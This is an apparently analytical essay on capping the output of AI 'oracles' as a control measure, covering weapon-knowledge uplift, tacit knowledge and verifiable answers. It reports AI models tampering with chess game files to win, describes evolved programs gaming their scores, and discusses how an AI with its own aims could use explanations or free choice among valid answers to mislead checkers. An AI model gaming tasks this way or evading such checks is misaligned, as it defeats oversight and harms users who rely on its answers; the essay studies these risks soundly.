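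Ten weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. Alibaba followed within days, and Google in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. R1 came close to o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

This was probably in part a fast response to a feasibility disclosure. OpenAI had shown that a particular kind of training kept improving results as more computing power went into it, which is what a laboratory needs to know before it commits its computers. But DeepSeek was already working in this direction, having published the reinforcement-learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Competitors could also use o1 itself and study its answers. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek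 benefited from copied data as well as from learning what was possible. Nobody knows when R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had kept its result secret.

Publishing R1's method had a more traceable effect. Within days, a group at Berkeley reported that it had reproduced the main behaviour in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. At that price, a great many people who learn that something is possible can afford to try it themselves.

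In mathematics it is harder to find an announcement that sped anyone up. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within two days of each other that their systems had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, so neither can have been copying the other. Days later two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, reported the same score using a Google model that was already on sale, which they had set up to check and correct its own proofs. The news may have encouraged them, but they could equally have done it without that encouragement.

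Something similar happened in January 2026, when people using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported a proof for one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Reports of more such proofs followed within weeks. The first success surely led some people to try the other problems, but the model was only a month old, and a better tool would be expected to produce a wave of results anyway. It is just as hard to separate these two causes when AI systems find software flaws. Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite, and in May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 had found one in the Linux kernel. Better models are enough to explain the second report, whether or not the first influenced it.

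The clearest evidence of acceleration concerns particular flaws, whoever finds them. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a severe flaw and released a repair. Amazon's security staff saw attackers trying to exploit it within hours. About a week later the developers disclosed further flaws nearby, which researchers had found while trying to bypass the repair. This is an example of an attention hazard, because the code was already public and the disclosure gave people a reason to look at that part of it. The repair also showed them what had been wrong, so they learned much more than that a flaw existed.

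### Known to be possible, and still not built

Knowing that something is possible is not nearly enough to achieve it. Everyone has known since 1945 that nuclear weapons work, and much of the outline of how to build them has been in print for as long. Yet only ten states have built them, including South Africa, which later gave them up.

That count overstates the difficulty, because most states never tried. Some, such as Japan, could probably build a bomb and have chosen not to. Governments that did try are better evidence. Iraq worked on a bomb through the 1980s and didn't have one when it went to war in 1991. Libya bought equipment and weapon designs from a smuggling network, and gave up in 2003 without having come close. Both knew a bomb was possible, and Libya also had a good deal of the data. Both would be in the first row of the table above. They lacked industry, materials and experienced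 people. The skill needed to use written instructions is an obstacle for other weapons too.

Even a strong research programme can pursue the wrong design after learning correctly that something is possible. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes how intelligence from the United States first interested Soviet scientists in the hydrogen bomb. They spent years on an early American design that Fuchs had passed on and didn't abandon it until early 1954, although the Americans had found by 1950 that it couldn't be made to work. Fuchs had also passed on an idea that proved central to the design that succeeded, but neither the Soviet scientists nor the Americans saw its importance at the time. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, but the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test about how to build one.

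The Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb of their own design in 1953, so the false lead from their spies didn't stop them. But a list of ten possible routes is less useful with the wrong one marked than with none marked, and the spies had no way of knowing whether they were marking the right one.

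## Why do moves in a game differ from designs that get built?

The outputs of many specialised AI systems have no effect until people act on them, just as news that a bomb is possible changes the world mainly because somebody then builds one. The possible effects depend heavily on the kind of output. A chess or Go move affects only the game, but a laboratory can make a protein from its sequence and put it into a cell.

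The difference in length, about 5 bits against 1,297, doesn't explain this. An engine that made one move per second for a year would emit about 160 million bits, enough to specify more than 120,000 proteins, but it would only have rearranged pieces.

### What makes a game closed

Chess moves are harmless because the rules fix every consequence of every legal output. They determine which moves are legal in any position and which position each move leads to. A game with this property is *closed*. Its operators can also enforce the rules without judgment or expertise, because a program can check whether a move is legal. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that a record of moves either is a valid game of chess or is not.

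If no legal move in a closed game can affect anything outside the board, b (the chance that a fixed message does harm) is zero, so the bound of 2^n times b is also zero for any n. The operators don't have to trust the engine or limit how much it plays, because even an engine with hostile aims could do nothing worse than play badly.

This is true of chess only as an abstract system. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) distinguishes the reduced world of chess engines from the sport that people play. People play the sport for money and titles, on computers that have faults, and the rules of chess don't cover any of these things.

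### When a program accepts more than a move

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an entry that a student produced by artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies a program and keeps the versions that score best. Versions that immediately chose a square extremely far from the play won many games, because the opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

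The message that caused the crash could have been very short. Naming a square up to 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns away in any direction takes about 35 bits. A program that stores every square in between needs room for 10 billion squares, more than a hundred times what an ordinary computer could hold in memory at the time. Nobody had planned an attack. The move came from an evolutionary process that kept whatever won.

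A legality check might not have prevented this, because on an infinite board no move is too far away to be legal. A limit on the length of each move would have prevented it. On a fixed 19-by-19 board, a move takes only 8.5 bits, and a message that short can't specify a square outside the board. So although a closed game is safe at any length, a tight format for each move can help keep it closed.

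Even legal moves can have effects the designers never intended. Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that a team at the University of Freiburg evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of ordinary moves that completed the first level without advancing to the next. The platforms then blinked and the points kept rising. The best known score went from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of another version of the game hadn't known about the fault, even after decades of play. The program did no damage outside the game, but the rules in the code, which governed its play, differed from the ones people thought they had written.

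A chess task is no longer a closed game if the player can run commands on the computer hosting it. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some AI models, told to beat a strong chess engine and given this kind of access, sometimes tampered with the game's files instead of winning by legal play. Their output channel included these commands as well as chess moves.

One remedy is to put a small, separate program between the player and the game. It lists the legal moves, accepts a number that picks one, and ignores everything else. This is the same idea as the provability oracle's verifier, and it has the same weakness, because a fault in the program would reopen the channel. But listing legal chess moves is a simple task that many people have programmed and tested, so a fault is much less likely than in a program that has to accept arbitrary text.

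### When people carry a move out of the game

A move can also have effects outside the game if a person uses it there, such as when a player cheats by secretly getting moves from an engine. Former world champions Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand have both said that a player of their strength would gain a great deal from a single hint that didn't name a move.

A reader's comment on Schneier's *Cheating at Chess* gives a hearsay example. In a 1996 game against Anand, Garry Kasparov supposedly hesitated between two moves, chose one and eventually drew. A commentator's chess program then showed him that the other move would have won. If the story is true, one bit telling him which move to play would have turned the draw into a win.

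In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the value of whole moves. He had two copies of the chess engine Stockfish play each other at the level of a modest club player, while a full-strength copy could replace a few of White's moves with its own. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With no help, White averaged 0.515. Each figure below is an average over a million games.

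| Moves replaced, at most | At random moments | When the gain passes a fixed threshold | When the gain is at least what waiting should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |

One superhuman move at a random moment did not raise White's score, but one at a well-chosen moment raised it by 0.19, to 0.705. Under the standard rating formula, that is the expected score against an opponent rated about 150 points lower. If a game lasts 40 moves with 35 options at each, there are 1,400 possible one-move hints, so the helper's message carries about 10 bits. Supplying all of White's moves would take 205 bits.

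People would probably gain less than the engines did. Keren compared the engines with people of about the same rating and found that the people more often failed to win from a good position. He therefore lowers his estimate for one well-timed move from 0.71 to 0.63. His test also can't confirm what Carlsen and Anand said, because his helper supplied the move itself. The value of a smaller hint depends more on the person who gets it. A world champion who learns only that a winning move exists will often find it, but a weak player may not.

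Such short messages are also hard to detect. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) simulated players who played an engine's move only in the hardest positions. A monitor that measured the quality of their moves over matches of up to 60 games almost always caught players who used the engine for a third of their moves, but rarely caught those who used it for only a handful.

What people have staked on the result limits the harm that cheating can do. In a chess tournament, the stakes are usually money, a title and somebody's reputation. If two governments agreed to settle a border dispute by a game of chess, the same 10 bits from the engine could move the border. Limiting the length of the engine's output or checking that its moves are legal would not reduce the risk.

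Moves in some games are easier to use in the real world because they resemble real actions. A knight's move in chess doesn't correspond to anything a general can do. But if a detailed war simulation had the same roads, bridges and troops as a real border, officers could copy a winning plan directly. Every move in the simulation might then be military advice, even if the software were completely isolated.

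### What happened when a laboratory built an AI's designs

A biological design is meant to be built. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) used an AI system called Evo to write new genes, then tested them in the laboratory. Evo is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

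The next step was to design a whole virus. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, first released in September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome has 5,386 letters, each one of four possibilities, so it takes about 10,800 bits to write down, which is less than a page of text.

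The models had learned from the DNA of more than two million phages, and the researchers trained them further on about 15,000 relatives of ΦX174. They generated thousands of sequences, discarded those that failed a series of computer checks and chose 302 to build. They managed to assemble 285, and 16 of those (5.6%) produced phages that killed the target bacteria.

This is far better than chance. Earlier experiments found that about one in five random changes to a ΦX174 protein is fatal to the phage, so hardly any genome with 25 or more random changes should survive. Of the 42 designs with 25 to 50 protein changes, 11 worked.

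The working phages shared 93% to 99% of their sequence with natural ones. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, they differed from their nearest natural relatives by 67 to 392 mutations. If each mutation replaces one letter, a laboratory that already has the natural sequence needs only about 620 to 2,600 bits to write down the new one. Here again, the receiver's knowledge shortens the message, so a cap set just below 10,800 bits would not have blocked any of these designs.

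Unlike the rules of chess, nothing written in advance fixes what a genome will do. King and colleagues ran into this at several points:

- None of six widely used gene-finding programs could find all 11 genes in ΦX174, although it was the first DNA genome that anyone sequenced. The researchers had to write their own program.
- All 302 chosen designs had passed the computer checks, yet most of those that the team built didn't work.
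- Seven of the 16 working phages picked up mutations while the team was making or growing them, and some of these mutations were essential to their survival.
- Fifteen of the 16 also attacked a second strain of *E. coli*, which biologists had not associated with ΦX174. The natural phage turned out to attack it too.

The phages could also produce genomes that the AI system had never written. The team mixed all 16 with ΦX174 and exposed them to bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. Within two rounds, new phages appeared that could kill the resistant bacteria. This is promising for medicine, since doctors could use such mixtures against infections that resist treatment. One of the new phages consisted of five pieces from two of the designed phages, plus two further mutations, so someone who had inspected every sequence the system produced would not have seen its genome.

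The experiment wasn't dangerous, because the phages infect bacteria, not people, and the team chose both the virus and its host partly for safety. But the results show why an argument based on a tiny b is so hard to make for a biological design. If the available checks can't reliably predict whether a small, familiar virus will work, they are unlikely to support a claim that an unfamiliar design has a one in a billion chance of doing harm.

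### The builder as a gate

Because a sequence on a screen has no effect on living things, somebody can still stop it before it does. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* notes that people have to turn a digital design into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it, and that each stage is a chance to reduce the risk. (These stages also take laboratory skill.)

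Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it. Before filling an order, a company can do *synthesis screening*, which means comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who is buying it. Screening works on the output itself, so the company doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI system wrote the sequence, or why. It therefore covers both human misuse and an AI system with harmful aims of its own.

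Screening removes dangerous messages from the list instead of shortening every message. If it stops 99% of harmful orders and lets all harmless ones through, the risk falls by a factor of 100 and medical researchers keep their full-length designs. As with proteins, the 2^n bound gives no protection at this length, and a shortened genome might be useless.

However, the 99% would have to hold for the orders that matter. A company might measure it on dangerous sequences it already knows, while a hostile system would look for designs outside that set. *From prompts to genomes* makes the related, more general point that the less a generated genome resembles known genomes, the less anyone can learn about its safety by comparing it with them, and the more important it becomes to test what it does. The 16 phages were not an extreme case of this, since all were recognisable relatives of ΦX174.

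Screening also depends on companies choosing to do it. In a commentary published alongside the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws that require it, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). If nine companies screen every order and a tenth doesn't, a person with a dangerous sequence can order it from the tenth.

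The makers of an AI system can also add a safeguard by limiting what it knows. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data, and King and colleagues report that this prevented the original model from designing such viruses. But the exclusion protects people only from that model, whereas a company that screens its orders can catch a dangerous sequence from any model, including one whose makers took no precautions.

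### Code, chip layouts and trading orders

Many outputs fall between a chess move and a genome. Computer code is closer to the genome because its purpose is to make something happen, but it needs no factory. A person can run it seconds after the system writes it and copy it easily. The best place to control it is therefore the machine it runs on. A program on a sealed test computer can change little except that computer, which makes it close to a move in a closed game, while the same program on a bank's server could move money.

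Checking a program's form reveals very little about its effects. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result from computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They also describe an evolutionary system for repairing faulty software, which scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a set of target files. One candidate, a valid program, deleted those files. Because of the way the test worked, it and all the other candidates then got perfect scores.

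A chip layout usually has to be made in a factory, so people have time to examine it and the manufacturer can refuse to make it. But a layout can have effects that its diagram doesn't reveal. In an experiment by Adrian Thompson, also described by Lehman and colleagues, an evolutionary algorithm arranged the connections on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the chip did so perfectly. Thompson then switched off parts that an engineer reviewing the diagram would have dismissed because they had no connection to the main circuit. The chip performed worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing the rest electromagnetically. The circuit also relied on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

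Trading orders look the most like chess moves. An order to buy or sell one of 4,096 shares in one of 1,024 quantities takes 23 bits, and an exchange can reject anything that doesn't fit the format. The exchange's rules also determine how it matches orders, so the immediate result is as definite as a move on a board. The later effects are less definite because other investors react to the new price, and companies and pension funds depend on it.

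An exchange or a broker can still limit the damage by capping the size of each order and the total per day, or by halting trading when prices move too fast. These measures limit the stakes directly, which a cap on bits can't do because, in a fixed format, an order for a million shares is as long as an order for one.

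## How much information does a biological or chemical weapon require?

The amount of information required depends on what the recipient already knows. An experienced chemist may need only one missing fact, which fits into ten bits. A beginner may also lack years of training that is hard to put into any message. A limit on output that prevents a beginner from making a weapon may therefore make no difference to the chemist.

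Computer scientists measure this dependence with *conditional complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a text x on a computer that already holds background knowledge y. The program may have to spell out nearly all of x if y is empty, but it only has to give x's location if y is a library that contains x.

### Pointing to a text instead of writing it

Forty bits can distinguish about 1.1 trillion messages, enough to give every document in a collection of a trillion its own number. That number would have at most twelve digits, fewer than a payment card number. Looking through the whole collection at one document per second would take about 32,000 years.

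In practice, a search engine might cut the trillion documents to a thousand, so identifying the right one would take only ten more bits. An oracle would then mostly add judgment, since many of the thousand may be wrong or incomplete. An expert could recognise the right document after some reading, but a beginner could not, and might be unable to follow it even if the oracle identified it.

A 40-bit pointer to a dangerous document is useful only if the document already exists and the receiver can access it. Without that access, an oracle with enough output bandwidth could still write out the full text. A cap on output therefore works best when combined with restricted access to the document.

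### One missing fact or a hundred

Suppose a project requires ten choices, each with 1,024 options, and only one combination works. An oracle gives a correct ten-bit answer about one of the choices.

| Receiver | Choices still unknown | Chance that one guess is right, before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who lacks one fact | 1 | 1 in 1,024 | certain |
| A specialist in a related field | 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
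| Someone who knows only the aim | 10 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^27 |

In every row, the answer multiplies the chance by about a thousand, the most that the theorem on misuse allows for ten bits, but only the expert can use the answer.

The oracle helps the expert more when each option takes longer to test. If a test takes a minute, the expert would find the right option unaided in about eight and a half hours on average, so the oracle saves a day's work. If a test takes a week, the oracle saves almost ten years.

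The table covers only choices, but someone also has to carry out the steps. Suppose a beginner and an expert both have perfect instructions for ten steps, and the beginner performs each step correctly half the time and the expert 95% of the time. The expert completes all ten in about 60% of attempts and the beginner in about 0.1%. Better instructions can't close that gap, because the instructions are already perfect.

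### What the papers left out

Much of the difference between these two people is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice or personal contact and find hard to put in writing. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, the kind that people can record in documents and computer files.

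The best-known study of tacit knowledge in a laboratory, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them.

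Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Even then, the first attempt often failed and they had to go back with more questions. One group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

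Some of the papers were incomplete on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. The developers also didn't know which details mattered. One had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One British team found the electrodes impossible to make. A second team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American team built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

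Details like these matter for a limit on output because they can be stated very briefly once somebody has identified them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. An oracle would have needed ten bits to pick "shorten that wire" from a list of about 1,000 possible faults.

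Some seemingly tacit knowledge may be explicit knowledge that nobody has noticed yet, and an AI system that understood the apparatus better than its inventors did could put that knowledge into words. Skills such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy are harder to put into words. Collins doesn't distinguish such skills from unnoticed explicit knowledge, and he allows that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without any contact with a laboratory that had built one. One British and one French laboratory had a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians had theirs.

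### Weapons programmes that had the documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extend the argument to nuclear weapons. They argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the Soviet Union had Fuchs's detailed description of the American bomb and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to develop the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

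Neither comparison isolates the effect of skill. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country the war had devastated, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions for the bomb.

In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave its designers all the written knowledge of the first. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. The designers had enough money, materials and documents. Their inexperience was only part of the problem, because they had also chosen unfamiliar materials and a different kind of design. Dennis adds that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War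 the country had only about 50 people at that level.

Biological programmes ran into similar difficulties. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examines past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concludes that having the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how a programme organised its work, how well its managers ran it and whether its staff could learn from each other. In the Soviet Union, according to a summary of her findings in an ISSF roundtable, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led people to concentrate on "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel's study of one Soviet facility in Kazakhstan, likewise argues that money, recipes and equipment are not enough for a working programme.

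Ouagrham-Gormley thinks covert programmes have the most difficulty, because people who have to keep secrets can't pass on what they learn. Anyone who builds such a weapon illegally faces the same problem. An AI adviser might reduce it, since a member of the group could ask for help without involving another person, although the company that runs the system might notice.

One of her smaller cases is the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientifically trained members. Its attempts with biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, but its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people. How much knowledge a group needs therefore depends on the weapon as well as on the builder, and a group that falls far short of a military programme can still kill people.

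### Rebuilding, buying and automating skill

All these histories also support a reply to the argument from tacit knowledge, that people who lack a skill can get it in other ways. Dennis himself thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, though he expects it to cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay the result. The people who built the first atomic bomb acquired the skills as they went along, starting from what they knew of physics and chemistry and, in many cases, from what they had learned repairing radios as boys.

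MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, who knew nothing about weapons design, to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design but never had to build it, so the experiment shows that capable people can design a bomb using explicit knowledge, but not whether they could build one.

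People can also buy equipment that replaces skill. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't get one to work without hiring a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence. Now a company can order an accelerator from a supplier. Dennis describes the same change in PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but today laboratories buy a machine.

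Automation could allow a text channel to carry even skills that nobody could write down for a person, because a machine that performs every step needs a program, and a program is text. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents have already done better than the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks. However, writing instructions for a robot is still some way from having a robot that can recover when an experiment goes wrong.

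If equipment continues to reduce the skill users need, a fixed cap on output will protect less over time, because a shorter message will be enough to produce the same result. Operators who set a cap assuming that users need months of practice would have to revise it whenever someone started selling a machine that made the practice unnecessary.

### A trial in a working laboratory

The historical cases all predate AI systems that can answer questions about laboratory work. The relevant measure for such a system is its *uplift*, which is how much its help increases a person's chance of completing a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of uplift in a physical laboratory so far. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that together model the work of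 making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Neither group received technical training or a protocol, and both had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

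| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the core tasks, as the researchers had assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the core tasks, as outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row compares four people who succeeded in one group with five in the other, too few to show much about which group did better. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, a step they added after the trial. They estimate that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small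 disadvantage and a large benefit, but it makes anything close to a tenfold uplift very unlikely for these users and models.

Modest gains could still matter if they multiplied across steps. Raising a beginner's success at each of ten independent steps from 50% to 70% would make completing the whole sequence 29 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this, because AI's estimated effect on success at the three core tasks together was a factor of 1.3, slightly lower than for a single task. People with AI got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

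The results only partly support the idea that lack of manual skill is the obstacle. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, and more than half of the beginners managed it even without AI. Many more failed at a task that involved choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right reagents. AI users requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones because the models often got those choices wrong. Missing or false information held these beginners back, as did lack of skill, and a more accurate model could supply the correct information.

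Developers have released much stronger models since the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials themselves and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process.

### Tests of knowledge and advice

AI helps much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better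 alone than when beginners used them. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In several of these tests, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the answer marks each one as true or false, which takes 4 to 10 bits. One of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. A leading model had already scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on it. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this, but an oracle limited to ten bits per answer could have achieved the same score.

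However, the expert who wrote the question had already recognised the problem, described it and thought of the plausible explanations. A few bits are enough for a user who can do the same, but other users have to ask for a full explanation.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people without expertise who used AI models to write laboratory instructions had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with people who used only the internet. If one in ten would have succeeded without AI, about one in three would succeed with it. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, every leading model the institute tested outscored the human experts, and the best models scored almost 90% higher.

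The institute also reports from internal studies that beginners can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who consulted the model more during the experiment succeeded more often. The extra advice may not have caused this, since persistent people are likely both to ask more questions and to finish more tasks. In Hong's trial, heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

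The evidence suggests that by 2025 AI systems had mostly overcome the shortage of written knowledge but had much less effect on beginners' ability to do hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reaches a similar conclusion.

AI companies have had to decide on safeguards before this evidence was settled. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's own trials, AI notably helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this result contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described the safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for requiring them. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. Hong's trial, which included Opus 4 among its models, found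 no clear increase in completed work. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, since a better plan doesn't guarantee better results in the laboratory.

Both companies' lower thresholds concern help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, while their higher ones concern help for experts or state programmes, for example those trying to make something new. A system could cross the lower threshold by patiently teaching people. To cross the higher one, it would have to supply information that the experts don't have, which could take much less text than the teaching.

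### What weeks of help add to one short answer

In Hong's trial, participants with access to AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. If each answer filled one page, each participant received about 13 million bits from the models. The estimated uplift from this large amount of output was modest. A single ten-bit answer would probably have given the same people almost no help.

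A long exchange is useful largely because the adviser can respond to problems that have actually occurred. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and each can go wrong in 32 ways. A manual written in advance has to cover all 640 faults. At a tenth of a page per fault, that takes 64 pages, or about 900,000 bits. An adviser who can see what went wrong only has to name one of 32 causes, which takes 5 bits. Even if every step fails once, the advice totals 100 bits.

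The user's question supplies the rest of the information. A photograph or description of a failed experiment can contain millions of bits, and a limit on the system's output doesn't restrict its input. Anyone who could list the possible causes of a failure could still get almost all of this troubleshooting help under a cap of ten bits per answer. To block it, operators would have to limit the total output over the whole project to well under 100 bits, or limit how many questions one person may ask about the project.

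Beginners would find it hard to take advantage of this. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask next, or may not notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. But they could get a list of possible causes from a less capable AI system with no cap, then ask the capped one to choose. How much a cap on the best system protects against beginners therefore depends partly on what other systems they can use.

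Some help can't be given in short answers. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows how a person holds the equipment and what a healthy sample looks like. Learners also need time to practice, which no adviser can do for them.

A limit on output hinders beginners the most, because they need a great deal of explanation, but they were unlikely to succeed anyway. It hinders an expert who is missing one fact the least. The limit could still be worthwhile, since there are far more beginners than experts. To guard against experts, though, developers would do better to control who may ask about dangerous subjects than to shorten the answers.

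## Can people check a short answer without being told more?

Controlling who may question an oracle does not show whether its answers are right. If an oracle reports only that a bridge is safe, an engineer can accept the answer, reject it or redo the whole calculation. An explanation would let the engineer check details such as the load the oracle assumed. But a one-page explanation can carry about 14,000 bits, compared with one for the bare answer, and a system with aims of its own could use them to make a false answer convincing. Limiting an oracle's output can therefore make it less persuasive but also make its mistakes and lies harder to find.

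Not every question raises this conflict, because some answers need no explanation.

### Answers that are easy to check

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 2,021 takes some searching, but anyone who hears "43 and 47" can check the answer by multiplying them. For a 1,000-bit number, the search can take an enormous amount of computing, but a laptop can still check the proposed factors in a fraction of a second. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives another example, a set of choices that satisfies every condition on a list. For instance, an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it. Formal proofs can also be hard to find but easy to check, and the provability oracle's verifier relies on this.

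An answer of this kind can be long and still leave the oracle very little choice. If an answer has 1,000 bits but only two of the 2^1,000 possible strings pass the check, the oracle freely chooses just one bit. Factoring a 1,000-bit product of two different primes is almost exactly this case, because the oracle can write the factors in either order and nothing else passes. If the operators require the smaller factor first, only one answer passes, but the oracle can still refuse to answer, so it again has two options.

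The union bound then depends on the number of answers that pass, not their length. If a randomly picked passing answer would do harm with probability b, an oracle with k bits of free choice among those answers does harm with probability at most 2^k × b.

Even one bit of free choice can matter greatly. Suppose a chemist asks an oracle for a molecule that binds to a certain protein, and exactly two molecules pass the test, one of which is poisonous. The oracle decides which one the chemist gets, and the test won't reveal the difference because it doesn't check for toxicity.

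### Unneeded steps and standard forms

Formal proofs leave an oracle more choice than factors do. A proof can contain true statements that it doesn't need, and a proof checker accepts them because each follows from the axioms. The oracle can also reorder steps that don't depend on each other.

| Answer | Versions that pass | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different prime factors, in either order | 2 | 1 bit |
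| Two prime factors, smaller first | 1 | 0 bits |
| A proof with ten independent steps, in any order | about 3.6 million | 21.8 bits |
| The same proof with 20 optional extra lines | about 3.8 trillion | 41.8 bits |

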